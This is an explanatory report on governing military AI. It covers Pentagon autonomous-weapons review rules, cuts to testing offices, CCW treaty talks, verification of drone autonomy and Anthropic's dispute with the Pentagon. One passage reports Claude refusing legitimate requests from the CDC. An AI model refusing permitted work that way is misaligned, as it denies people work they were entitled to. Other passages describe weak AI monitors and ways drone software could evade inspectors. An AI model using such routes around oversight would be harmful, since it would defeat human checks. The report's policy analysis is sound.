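The unit could instead take 50 drones to a war zone and call the trip an experiment, because the definition of fielding excludes tests, exercises and experiments. But the definition includes operational use of prototypes, so attacking real enemy launchers should require the review. The unit would avoid the review only if nobody challenged the "experiment" label.

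If the war were going badly, the deputy secretary could waive the senior review. The rules would still require testing and a legal review of the drone, though an urgent schedule would probably shorten both.

Even a drone that passed every review could later behave differently from the one officials approved. Enemy crews might disguise their launchers as lorries, and the company might retrain the classifier every month in response. The directive requires a new senior review only if the weapon's algorithms, targets or surroundings "substantially differ" from those already approved. Adding fuel lorries as targets should count as a substantial difference. One month's retraining probably wouldn't, but after twelve rounds the drone might attack objects it would have ignored in the original tests. The directive also requires further testing after such changes, so the testers are the main safeguard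 at this point.

Of these routes, the software update seems most likely to cause trouble, because a busy programme office could treat a new targeting mode as routine maintenance without acting in bad faith.

### The rewrite and the push for speed

In June, President Trump ordered an update to the directive by early September in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), but the 2023 text is still the latest public version. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, treated the update as still to come in late July. The memorandum also called for a classified annex, so some new rules may be secret. A 2023 law requires the Pentagon to tell Congress's defence committees, but not the public, when it changes the directive.

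Weak rules can endanger the army that adopts them as well as civilians. A week after the order, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, warned Hegseth in a letter that a rapid rewrite could put American and allied troops at risk. He asked how the Pentagon would reduce the danger if it shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to use their judgement.

Human Rights Watch (2026) seems to have been mistaken, or at least premature, when it wrote in March that the Pentagon's January AI strategy had "apparently removed" the human-judgment requirement. A strategy can leave out a rule without repealing it, and Arms Control Today still described the requirement as part of the directive in its July issue. An order to update the directive also makes sense only if the directive was still in force.

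The Pentagon's strategy sets up seven "pace-setting projects", including work on drone swarms and on AI agents that help manage battles, and treats moving too slowly as a greater risk than using imperfect models. It also provides for a board that can waive requirements that come from Pentagon policy rather than law. These could include the weapon reviews required by Directive 3000.09, which is Pentagon policy, but there is no public evidence that the board has used its power on one.

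The office that runs these projects, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, has also lost some of its independence. It reported directly to the deputy secretary until August 2025, when the Pentagon put the under secretary for research and engineering in charge of it (Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025)). Andrew Mapes, who works there, said the move sent "strong signals" that applied AI was a priority (Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026)). But the under secretary, who is responsible for speeding up military AI, is also one of the three officials who must approve an autonomous weapon before development.

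Williams (2026) reports in *Under new management* that in July 2026 Hegseth ordered the creation of a "direct reporting portfolio manager" for offensive and defensive unmanned systems. A portfolio manager normally oversees purchases, budgets and schedules, so what the article describes as new oversight may reduce duplication without adding an independent check on safety. The planned Autonomous Warfare Command may not add one either, because it would be an organisation for using drones.

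Hegseth also issued guidance in November to speed up approvals for buying and fielding weapons that shoot down drones, according to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026). These weapons are among the safer ones to approve quickly, since an attacking drone has nobody aboard. The main danger is to friendly aircraft and to people beneath the falling debris.

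### Cuts to the offices that check

The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation runs an independent office that sets standards for realistic weapons tests and judges whether the weapons it oversees have met them. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office's authorised civilian staff cut from 126 to 30 and ended its contractor support within seven days. His memo projected savings of $300 million a year, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. Staffing later partly recovered, but Arms Control Today reports that the Pentagon's 2027 request would cut the office's budget by two-thirds.

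Such a small office may give little attention to cheap drones. Under the directive, it approves test plans for major programmes and any others designated for its oversight. The armed services must test the rest themselves, so the service that wants the drone also judges whether it works.

Testing can improve without getting slower. In December 2025, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, made 13 recommendations for updating the Pentagon's testing policies so that troops could get weapons sooner (*Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025)). Cutting testing staff also saves time, but faults may then appear in combat rather than in tests.

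A GAO report from October 2026 found that AI projects did not always closely follow the Pentagon's own guidelines, according to *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026). The projects included tools for recognising targets and seeing through camouflage. According to Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026), a GAO audit found that the Pentagon's AI oversight office was 70 percent understaffed, nearly half of its responsible-AI plan was unfinished and its main coordinating council had gone months without meeting. Bureaucracy Times is a little-known site, so the exact figures need more caution than the general finding.

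The Pentagon's inspector general can also audit AI programmes and see classified material. An earlier inspector general report found that the AI office was still developing a plan to carry out the department's AI adoption strategy. Inspectors general can expose such delays but can only recommend remedies. They are also vulnerable to political pressure, and President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and many others in January 2025.

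The Pentagon's offices for preventing civilian harm deal with how forces use weapons. After the 2021 Kabul strike, the Pentagon adopted a plan to reduce civilian casualties, opened a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence and placed specialists in its operational commands. In 2025 it moved to close the centre and the related policy office. Congress had required the centre by law, so the Pentagon could not abolish it on its own, but it could leave it with very few staff. Central Command went from ten specialists to one before the Minab strike. These specialists might have asked whether an old military building was now a school, though they would not have tested a drone's classifier.

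### What Congress has written into law

The defence act for 2025 includes a statement of policy that any use of AI should preserve the need for "positive human actions" when the military carries out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command*. The policy, which is weaker than a ban, protects the human steps that follow the decision, such as crews checking an order and launching a missile. It does not stop AI from assessing a warning or recommending a response.

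In 2024 the Biden administration issued a broader rule, which barred agencies from using AI to remove a human from actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's nuclear decisions. Trump's June 2026 memorandum rescinded the national security memorandum that the rule accompanied, along with that memorandum's "associated guidance". Officials had said in February that humans would keep control of nuclear decisions, so the change does not show that anyone plans to automate a launch, but it apparently removes a written rule that covered the information reaching the president.

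The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the defence bill for 2027 would partly replace it. The draft bans AI and autonomous systems from any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". It does not include a ban on AI in nuclear targeting, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill. The draft's ban would have legal force, which the 2025 statement lacks, but would cover less than the Biden rule did.

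For autonomous weapons, the draft would write the existing review process into law and define more fully what human judgment requires. Systems would have to let humans supervise and intervene, and record the data and logic behind each choice of target. The Pentagon would also have to record failures and near misses in a central repository. The aviation industry has long learned from near misses, and a record of drones that almost hit the wrong vehicle could be just as useful.

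The draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology but would require operators to be able to supervise and stop these weapons. Read strictly, that requirement would rule out drones that find and attack targets without a radio link, the kind that is most attractive where signals are jammed. The draft also gives the operational testing office more work just as the Pentagon proposes to cut that office's budget.

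The committee finished the 2027 draft in June 2026, but Congress had not enacted it by early December. The 2026 defence act, which is already law, requires a standardised framework for assessing the AI models the Pentagon uses, according to the Institute for Law & AI. The 2027 draft would go further by protecting the review of autonomous weapons from future secretaries, since a secretary can currently rewrite it without a vote.

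### The Pentagon's case for relying on commanders

The June memorandum makes commanders and heads of agencies responsible for lawful use of AI. Nguyen and Horowitz point out that this places accountability in the military chain of command rather than with outside regulators. The argument for this arrangement is that the law of war already covers every weapon, that commanders who break it can face punishment, and that commanders know the battlefield better than an official in Washington. According to the memorandum, "undue bureaucracy" under earlier administrations slowed the adoption of AI while rivals continued to develop theirs.

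The argument has some merit. A review that takes a year could leave soldiers using worse weapons, and armies have their own reasons to reject a drone that might attack friendly troops. The Pentagon also has much more experience controlling dangerous equipment than a new AI regulator would have.

But an army's self-interest protects its own soldiers better than foreign civilians. Command responsibility also works mainly after something has gone wrong, and it depends on evidence. If nobody tested a classifier in cities, a commander who used it there could plausibly claim not to have known the risk. If the system kept no record of why it chose a target, an investigator might be unable to disprove that. Relying on commanders is therefore an argument for strong testing and record-keeping.

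### Britain, France, China, Russia and Israel

Other governments publish less detail about how they approve autonomous weapons. The table compares their main public positions.

| Country | Main public policy | Position on human control | Bound by article 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Defence AI policy from 2022 and more detailed internal rules from 2024 | "Context-appropriate human involvement" in choosing and attacking targets | Yes |
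| France | Ministerial statements and a 2021 opinion from its defence ethics committee | Rejects fully autonomous lethal weapons but accepts partial autonomy | Yes |
| China | Position papers for UN talks | Supports human control but defines unacceptable weapons narrowly | Yes |
| Russia | A 2022 defence ministry concept for AI weapons | Supports human control in whatever form each state chooses | Yes |
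| Israel | No comparable public directive | Supports human judgement and says it reviews new weapons | No |

Britain comes closest to the American level of detail. Its 2024 rules assign named officials to oversee responsible AI, and it has described publicly how it carries out article 36 reviews. But the British term "context-appropriate" is as open to interpretation as the American "appropriate".

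France's ethics committee drew a clearer line by rejecting weapons that could change their own rules of engagement or act without any human supervision. It accepted weapons that make some decisions within limits set by a commander. This line could still be hard to apply to a drone that searches a small area for a particular kind of vehicle.

China's 2018 position paper listed five features of an unacceptable autonomous weapon, including being impossible to stop once started and learning in ways that exceed human expectations. Few commanders would want a weapon they could never stop, so a ban only on weapons with all five features would affect hardly any real system. China has not published detailed rules for how its forces approve autonomous weapons.

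Russia's stated support for human control is hard to reconcile with the drones that Ukrainian investigators described in Zaporizhzhia, which had no antennas for contact with an operator. Russia could argue that people exercised control when they programmed the route and the type of target, but that definition of control would allow almost any autonomous weapon.

Israel requires analysts to examine each target independently. That rule supposedly applied to the officers who said they spent 20 seconds checking each name produced by Lavender, an AI targeting system. Their account is disputed, but it shows why a published policy is little evidence of what a unit does unless someone outside the unit can check whether it follows the policy.

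## What have states agreed with one another?

No treaty deals specifically with military AI, although the law of war covers its use in attacks. States have so far produced a plan to write a document on autonomous weapons, and several UN resolutions and political promises. A treaty could let outsiders check what an army does, which national policies rarely allow. It would also be harder to abandon than a directive that one minister can rewrite.

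### How the CCW works

Most of the diplomacy takes place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. The convention itself is mostly procedural. Separate protocols each limit one type of weapon and bind only the states that join them. The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers had 111 parties in May 2026, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese account of the latest talks. That protocol is known for banning a weapon before armies used it, which is probably no longer possible for autonomous drones.

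The parties decide by consensus, so a proposal passes only if no state formally objects. One state could block a protocol that 127 others supported. The rule also covers procedure, so one state can hold up a meeting by objecting to its agenda. The expert group that drafts texts works by consensus too, which lets a state block a proposal there and again when the parties meet.

The United States defended this forum in 2024 on the grounds that its delegations routinely include people with military, technical and legal experience. The argument has some merit, because a text that states making autonomous weapons have helped to write is more likely to affect what they build. But these states also have the most to lose from strict limits, and any one of them can block an agreement because the forum decides by consensus.

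### What the experts had agreed

In 2023 the parties told the expert group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" but left open whether that instrument would be binding (CCW High Contracting Parties, 2025). The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to its chair's remarks in a United Nations transcript.

The report covers weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention. It leaves out cases in which the people who plan or carry out an attack decide on the specific target and the timing. For the weapons it covers, it sets out measures that would help states obey the law of war:

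- Keep the weapon under a responsible human chain of command.
- Limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the scale of the operation.
- Make it possible to stop or disable the weapon, where feasible.
- Guard against biased data and against automation bias.

The report also states that responsibility cannot pass to a machine. These measures are sensible, but "where feasible" is a large exception, because nobody can feasibly stop a drone that is hunting for targets behind the front without a radio link.

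The group could not agree on any new prohibition. According to 日本時事新聞, the ICRC said in a working paper that a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons had wide support but was left out of the final text.

States disputed even the word "control". Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that in 2025 the American delegation wanted to rely on the requirements of existing law and avoid a subjective approach that would vary from state to state. Austria replied that the law already contains similar ideas and that the CCW had introduced new concepts before. The American objection is fair, but it applies equally to the Pentagon's own phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment".

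### Who wanted what in November 2026

The CCW's parties hold a review conference about every five years, and the seventh began in Geneva on 16 November 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations on a treaty. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the expert group negotiate a new protocol within a year. Early in the week, a clear majority supported a slower version with a 2028 deadline, according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). The table compares these proposals with the American one and the final decision, using details from 日本時事新聞.

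| Proposal or decision | What the experts would write | Deadline | Meeting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Seven states | New protocol | Draft for the 2027 annual meeting | 25 days in 2027 |
| Slower version | New protocol | Draft for the 2028 annual meeting | 15 days a year |
| Final decision | Instrument of undecided legal status | Report to the 2028 annual meeting | 10 days a year |

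The United States argued that governments could apply a non-binding document without waiting for ratification and revise it as technology changed. It also argued that autonomy could reduce the danger to civilians and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. The point about revision is strong, since a treaty written around today's drones could become outdated, but a government can drop a non-binding rule as easily as it can update it.

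Jurist reports that Russia objected to the procedure and argued that existing law already governs these weapons. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*). France wanted a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, while Germany backed an "international instrument" rather than a binding protocol.

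The French and German positions are a little surprising, because both countries had joined a call by 50 states in October for a strict negotiating mandate. Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026) reports this, citing The Guardian. Their positions are consistent with that call if they wanted firm negotiations over a partly binding text.

Estimates of support for a treaty therefore depend on the question asked. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives a count from midway through the conference, though Jurist describes the 98 as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one. That is nearly twice as many states as joined the October call. Many more states favoured a binding text than opposed it, but some of that support was tentative.

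### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

Russia objected to the agenda on the first day, and the parties never adopted one. They continued informally to get around the veto, with observers such as the European Union shut out. Løvold, who favours a treaty, gives the most detailed account of how the text changed behind closed doors:

- Thursday evening: The draft offers "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol".
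- Friday afternoon: A new draft proposes a "framework protocol", a term that hardly anyone present seems to understand.
- Friday night: Supporters of a treaty accept an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements".
- Around 2:00 on Saturday: The draft is to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objects to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions".
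- By 3:30: "Elaborate" has replaced "negotiate", and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions has gone.

Some of this is hearsay, but the conference president, the Swiss diplomat Julien Thöni, confirmed to reporters the central point that some countries had objected to "negotiate" and the parties settled on "elaborate", according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that the treaty's supporters gave way because they feared leaving with nothing.

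The expert group now has two years to write an instrument by consensus. It must consider how existing law applies, what would help states follow it and whether it needs further development. It must also recommend whether the parties should adopt the result as a binding protocol. The group will meet on 1–5 March and from 30 August to 3 September 2027, and its chair will brief the parties that November. Its report is due in 2028.

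In ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement", while campaigners called it watered down. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. The decision is an advance on the old mandate because the experts will write an instrument instead of a list of elements for one. But every state that objected this year can object again in 2028, so a binding protocol by then looks unlikely unless Russia or the United States changes its position.

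### Banning some weapons and regulating the rest

Many treaty supporters favour a "two-tier" approach, which would ban the most dangerous autonomous weapons and limit how armies use the others. The ICRC wants to ban weapons whose effects users cannot adequately predict and weapons that target people. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) warns that users probably will not know who or what a weapon will strike, or when and where.

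The remaining weapons would face limits on what they could target, where they could operate and for how long, and a human would have to be able to supervise them and step in. The table is inferred from that approach and is not an official classification.

| Weapon | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| Drone that changes its own targets in ways nobody can predict | Banned |
| Drone that hunts soldiers | Banned |
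| Drone that hunts tanks in an empty wood while a supervisor watches | Allowed within limits |
| Ship's gun that fires on incoming missiles | Allowed within limits |
| Drone that homes in on a vehicle an operator chose | Outside the rules |

A ban on targeting people would deal directly with the soldier who tries to surrender to a drone. It would still leave loopholes. For example, a drone programmed to attack motorcycles targets objects but would kill the riders, and soldiers in Ukraine often ride motorcycles into battle. Negotiators would need to say whether attacking a vehicle that offers its rider no protection counts as targeting an object or a person.

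Armies would probably object more to the supervision rule. A strict version, like the similar rule in the US Senate's draft defence bill, would forbid drones that hunt for targets without a radio link, but an exception for jamming would allow nearly everything Russia and Ukraine are now trying.

A weaker version of the two tiers would ban only weapons that cannot comply with existing law. It would be much easier to agree on but would ban almost nothing new, because using such a weapon is already unlawful. Thöni told AFP that the next stage should establish "which weapons can be forbidden according to international humanitarian law" and which ones states can regulate. That wording could fit either version.

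### Votes in the General Assembly

The UN General Assembly decides by majority, so no single state can block a resolution there. Its resolutions on weapons are non-binding recommendations. The table shows the votes in its First Committee, where all UN members vote on disarmament drafts before the full Assembly does.

| Year | Subject | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Autonomous weapons | 164 | 5 | 8 |
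| 2024 | Autonomous weapons | 161 | 3 | 13 |
| 2024 | Military AI in general | 165 | 2 | 6 |
| 2025 | Autonomous weapons | 156 | 5 | 8 |
| 2025 | AI in nuclear command | 115 | 8 | 44 |
| 2026 | Autonomous weapons | 163 | 5 | 9 |

The 2023 resolution asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views on autonomous weapons, and the 2024 one set up consultations in New York open to states outside the CCW. None of the 21 initial sponsors of the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) had nuclear weapons. In October 2026 the committee urged the CCW's parties to move to negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained.

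Overall support for the resolutions on autonomous weapons barely changed, but the United States, the country with the largest military budget, switched sides. It voted for the resolutions of 2023 and 2024 and against those of 2025 and 2026.

The 2025 resolution on nuclear command, which called for humans to keep control of systems that use AI, was much more divisive. Both the United States and Russia opposed it. Governments may object to a resolution's other clauses or to the Assembly discussing their nuclear forces at all, so a vote against it is weak evidence that a government wants AI to launch missiles. It does suggest that the government will resist other states' attempts to write the rules.

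### Promises about nuclear decisions

In November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the first time the two countries' leaders had jointly said so. Shanahan treats the understanding as evidence of a growing international consensus, though one that is non-binding and, beyond these two countries, remains an agreement in principle rather than in practice. The understanding is a political statement rather than a treaty, and it has no method for checking compliance.

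The status of the understanding between the United States and China is uncertain now that Biden has left office. American officials said in February 2026 that humans would keep making these decisions. This is consistent with the understanding, but it was a statement of American policy and does not show that the US government still regards the understanding as a commitment to China. A short written reaffirmation by both governments would settle this with little effort.

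Britain, France and the United States made a broader promise in a 2022 UN working paper, to keep humans involved in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment". The word "informing" extends the promise to assessing a warning, as it does in the Biden administration's 2024 rule for American agencies. But the paper does not mention AI.

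An early draft of the Political Declaration, an American initiative on military AI, contained similar wording, but Shanahan notes that the published version does not mention nuclear weapons. Whatever the reason, the United States kept the clause in a text with two close allies and left it out of the one that the largest number of other states would sign.

Other states can do little to check any of these promises. Inspectors who could see how software filters American or Chinese warning data would also learn how to deceive it, so neither government would let them in. The two countries could still exchange general descriptions of which steps need a person's approval, and answer each other's questions about them. This exchange would not expose a government determined to cheat, but it might correct a mistaken belief that the other side had automated its response.

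### The Political Declaration and the REAIM summits

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it, but Russia and China have not. Endorsing states agree to check that weapons are legal, test systems, train users and have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses. They also agree to build in safeguards, such as the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. These commitments resemble the Pentagon's policy, so the United States was mostly encouraging other militaries to adopt its methods.

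The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits called REAIM, short for Responsible AI in the Military Domain. None of the documents from these summits is binding.

- The Hague, February 2023: About 60 states, including the United States and China, support a general "call to action".
- Seoul, September 2024: 61 states endorse a more detailed "blueprint", which includes human control over nuclear decisions. China does not endorse it.
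- A Coruña, Spain, February 2026: 35 of the 85 states present endorse a set of principles on matters such as human responsibility, testing and training. The United States and China both stay out.

The fall from 61 endorsements to 35 may partly reflect differences between the texts, and some governments may have stayed out for diplomatic reasons that had little to do with AI. The absence of both leading AI powers, the United States and China, is more worrying. The Hague text was vague enough for both to accept, but one of them has dropped out each time the text has become more specific.

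The table shows how outsiders could check each commitment. None of them provides for inspectors.

| Commitment | Binding? | Whom it covers | Possible check |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCW decision of 2026 | Sets the experts' task, but no limits on weapons | 128 parties | Chair's briefing in 2027 and report in 2028 |
| UN resolutions | No | Addressed to states generally | Votes and published national views |
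| Biden–Xi understanding | No | United States and China | Private talks and public statements |
| British, French and US pledge | No | Those three states | Published doctrine and questions at UN meetings |
| Political Declaration | No | More than 50 states | Published policies and voluntary exchanges |
| REAIM principles of 2026 | No | 35 states | Voluntary information on national oversight |

### Why a drone's autonomy is hard to verify

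Arms control has worked best with things that inspectors can count, such as missile silos, which are large, take months to build and show up on satellite images. Limits on autonomous drones could be harder to verify, because an autonomous drone may differ from a supervised one by a few lines of code.

A treaty might allow drones to attack vehicles only after an operator confirms each target. A drone with a camera, a small computer and a radio would comply if its software found a lorry, sent the picture to an operator and waited for an answer. But after an inspection, a technician could change one setting so that the drone attacks if it receives no answer within five seconds. Jamming could then turn it into an autonomous weapon, although it would look exactly the same to an inspector.

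Few armies would let an inspector read a drone's software, because an enemy could use the code to learn how to jam or fool the drone. A less intrusive method would use a digital fingerprint, which is a short number calculated from a program. The number almost certainly changes if anybody alters the program. Inspectors could approve one version and later compare its fingerprint with those of drones in the depot. But Ukrainian and Russian developers update their software constantly, and each legitimate update would also change the fingerprint. The check would also miss anything a technician installed at the front after the inspectors left.

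Designers could instead build a lock into the hardware so that the warhead arms only after an operator sends a code for a specific target. The lock would be much harder to change than a setting, but it requires a working communications link when the target is chosen, so an army facing heavy jamming would be reluctant to accept it. If the army could load the codes before launch, the operator would again be approving an area rather than a specific target.

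Records are probably the most practical option. A drone or its control station could store who approved a target, when, and what the screen showed, in a form that is hard to alter. Investigators could then ask for the record of a suspicious strike. A missing record would not prove a violation, since equipment breaks and drones explode, but a state that could never produce records would look suspicious.

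Examining wreckage also helps. Ukrainian investigators in Zaporizhzhia learned a lot from unencrypted code and missing antennas, but Russia could encrypt the code next time. An antenna would be cheap to add and would prove little, because a drone can carry a radio without using it.

A treaty can be useful even if verification is weak. The protocol on blinding lasers has no inspectors, yet armies seem largely to have respected it. The Biological Weapons Convention has none either, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge weapons programme in violation of it. Autonomous drones are harder to restrict than blinding lasers in one respect, because armies badly want them, whereas few commanders had much use for the lasers.

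### A treaty without the main military powers

Løvold concludes that states serious about binding rules will have to pursue them outside the CCW. States have done this before with landmines. After the CCW produced only weak limits in 1996, a group of states negotiated a complete ban on anti-personnel mines the following year. The United States, Russia and China never joined, but more than 160 states did, and they have destroyed over 55 million stockpiled mines. The ban also made the weapon less acceptable, which put some pressure on countries that stayed out.

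An autonomous weapons treaty could work similarly. Its members could agree on a strong text by majority vote, refuse to buy banned drones and stop their companies from making them. That would matter because many armies will buy autonomous weapons rather than design them. Other states could join later, as happens with most treaties.

The objection is that such a treaty would limit the states that least need limits. 日本時事新聞 argues that if China, Russia and North Korea stayed outside, Japan would accept limits while its neighbours' weapons remained unregulated. There is recent evidence for this view from the landmine ban. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland moved to withdraw from it because they feared Russia, which had never joined.

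A treaty on autonomous drones would probably come under more strain than the treaty on mines did. Mines can kill civilians for decades after a war, so even an army that uses them has reasons to dislike them. A drone that keeps working when its signals are jammed offers a large advantage and may leave no lasting danger. Ukraine would be very unlikely to give up such drones while Russia kept using them.

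States also have a route within the CCW. Stop Killer Robots (2026) points to article 8 of the convention, under which a majority of the parties can call a conference on a new protocol, open to all states. The campaign counted 66 of the 128 parties that had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text, one more than the 65 needed for a majority. But being ready to negotiate is a weaker commitment than forcing a conference over American and Russian objections, and the conference might still decide by consensus.

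A treaty outside the CCW seems most useful if it focuses on weapons that target people. Its members would give up less military advantage than under a ban on tank-hunting drones, and the moral case is easier to explain. Such a treaty is unlikely to change Russian or American behaviour soon. The CCW expert group can continue in the meantime, since a separate treaty would not prevent the major powers from accepting weaker rules in Geneva.

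### No specific rules on interrogation

None of these texts sets rules for questioning prisoners with AI. The CCW talks deal with weapons, and the nuclear pledges with nuclear decisions. The Political Declaration and the REAIM documents apply to military AI in general, so they are broad enough to cover an interrogation chatbot or a lie detector. But they do not address how long a machine may question someone, whether it may pose as a human, or how much weight an interrogator may give to its verdict. The Geneva Conventions and the ban on torture still apply, though they were not written with such software in mind.

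This gap might be easier to fill than the one for drones, because a prisoner can describe an interrogation, while a drone usually destroys itself and the evidence with it. The Third Geneva Convention already gives ICRC delegates the right to visit prisoners of war and talk to them without witnesses. Delegates could ask prisoners whether a machine had questioned them, for how long, and whether they had known it was a machine. However, states at war often delay or refuse these visits.

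## Can AI companies limit military use of their models?

A company that sells a language model can forbid uses that the law allows, such as questioning prisoners, so its rules could fill some of the gaps that treaties and Pentagon policies leave. But a company often can't see what its model does on a classified network, and a government that dislikes the rules can buy from a competitor. In 2026 the Pentagon went further and tried to stop all its contractors from doing business with Anthropic.

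### Usage policies, contracts and refusals

A usage policy lists what customers may not do with a model. The company can watch ordinary customers for violations and close their accounts. A contract can loosen or tighten the policy for a single customer. Anthropic's policy for Pentagon work, for example, had fewer restrictions than its commercial one and allowed offensive cyber operations.

Developers can also train a model to refuse certain requests. The training changes the model itself, so the refusals work wherever the model is deployed, even if nobody is monitoring its use. But they are crude, because a request to list the vehicles in a photograph looks the same whether the list is for a traffic survey or an air strike. Refusals can also block legitimate work. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public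 health agency, and Anthropic had to work with the government to fix the problem.

Separate monitoring programs can scan requests and block or report dangerous ones. They help a company enforce its rules only if the company runs them or can read their results.

### What Anthropic could see on classified networks

Once Anthropic had supplied its model for the Pentagon's networks, it could not read users' prompts, change the model or shut it down, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Claude Gov, the version for national security agencies, has a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the monitor can't intervene. The court called Anthropic's usage policy "a purely contractual limit".

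Earlier in the year, one insider had told Axios that Anthropic could see enough to be confident that the Pentagon followed its policies, while another doubted it (*Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma*). The court record favours the second insider's view. Anthropic had a motive to stress how little it could see, because the Pentagon was claiming it could sabotage Claude, but the government offered no evidence that Anthropic could see more.

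Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Bloomberg he did not know whether the company's tools had played a part in the Minab school strike, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. Anthropic would probably have learned of a breach of its rules only from a leak or from the Pentagon.

### From Project Maven to the 2025 contracts

In 2018 Google's engineers protested against the company's work on Project Maven, and Google gave up the contract. The Pentagon continued the project with other companies. Google also banned the use of its AI for weapons and some surveillance, but dropped that ban in 2025. OpenAI had removed its ban on "military and warfare" uses in 2024.

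The Intercept sued for the paperwork behind the Pentagon's July 2025 contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and obtained more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted. The companies agreed to build prototypes for purposes from logistics to warfighting, and to do a good deal besides supplying software:

- Brief the Pentagon on their current models and on what future ones might do.
- Comment on its plans for adopting AI.
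- Join tabletop exercises, which are simulations of real situations.
- Forecast the risks of their own upcoming models.

In return, they could receive briefings on military missions and threats to guide their development work.

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, argues that companies have a conflict of interest when they assess the dangers of their own products. She is right, but developers also know more about their models than anyone else. The Pentagon could use their forecasts as long as independent testers also examined the models.

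### Two limits and an ultimatum

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its new AI platform, and told Anthropic to replace every usage restriction with a clause allowing all lawful uses. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, which barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and in fully autonomous weapons, meaning those with no human in the loop.

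The capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026 deepened the mistrust. A senior official told Axios that an Anthropic executive had asked Palantir whether the raid used Claude, in a way that implied disapproval (*Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*). Anthropic denied this. It also told the Pentagon that it did not object to the use of its tools in the operation, and neither side disputed this in court.

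The dispute then came to a head within days:

- 24 February: Hegseth gives Amodei three days to accept "all lawful uses". If Anthropic refuses, he will either label it a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that he says could force the company to supply Claude without restrictions.
- 26 February: Amodei refuses.
- 27 February: President Trump orders every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth announces that no military contractor may do any business with the company. OpenAI reaches its own agreement with the Pentagon.
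- 3 March: Hegseth formally designates Anthropic a supply chain risk.
- 4 March: Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, emails Amodei that they are "very close" to a deal.

Michael had written the memo that justified the designation. He argued that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation, and that the company had become "increasingly hostile" in the press. The memo is hard to reconcile with his email two days later, or with the government's later work with Anthropic on Mythos, a new model that the National Security Agency reportedly began using in April.

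### Why two courts disagreed

Hegseth had used two different laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in separate courts.

| | San Francisco district court, 27 August | Washington appeals court, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A 2010 defence procurement provision | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Risk it covers | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may manipulate a product and deny its function |
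| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish Anthropic's public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Result | Anthropic won on nearly every claim | Anthropic lost, 2–1 |

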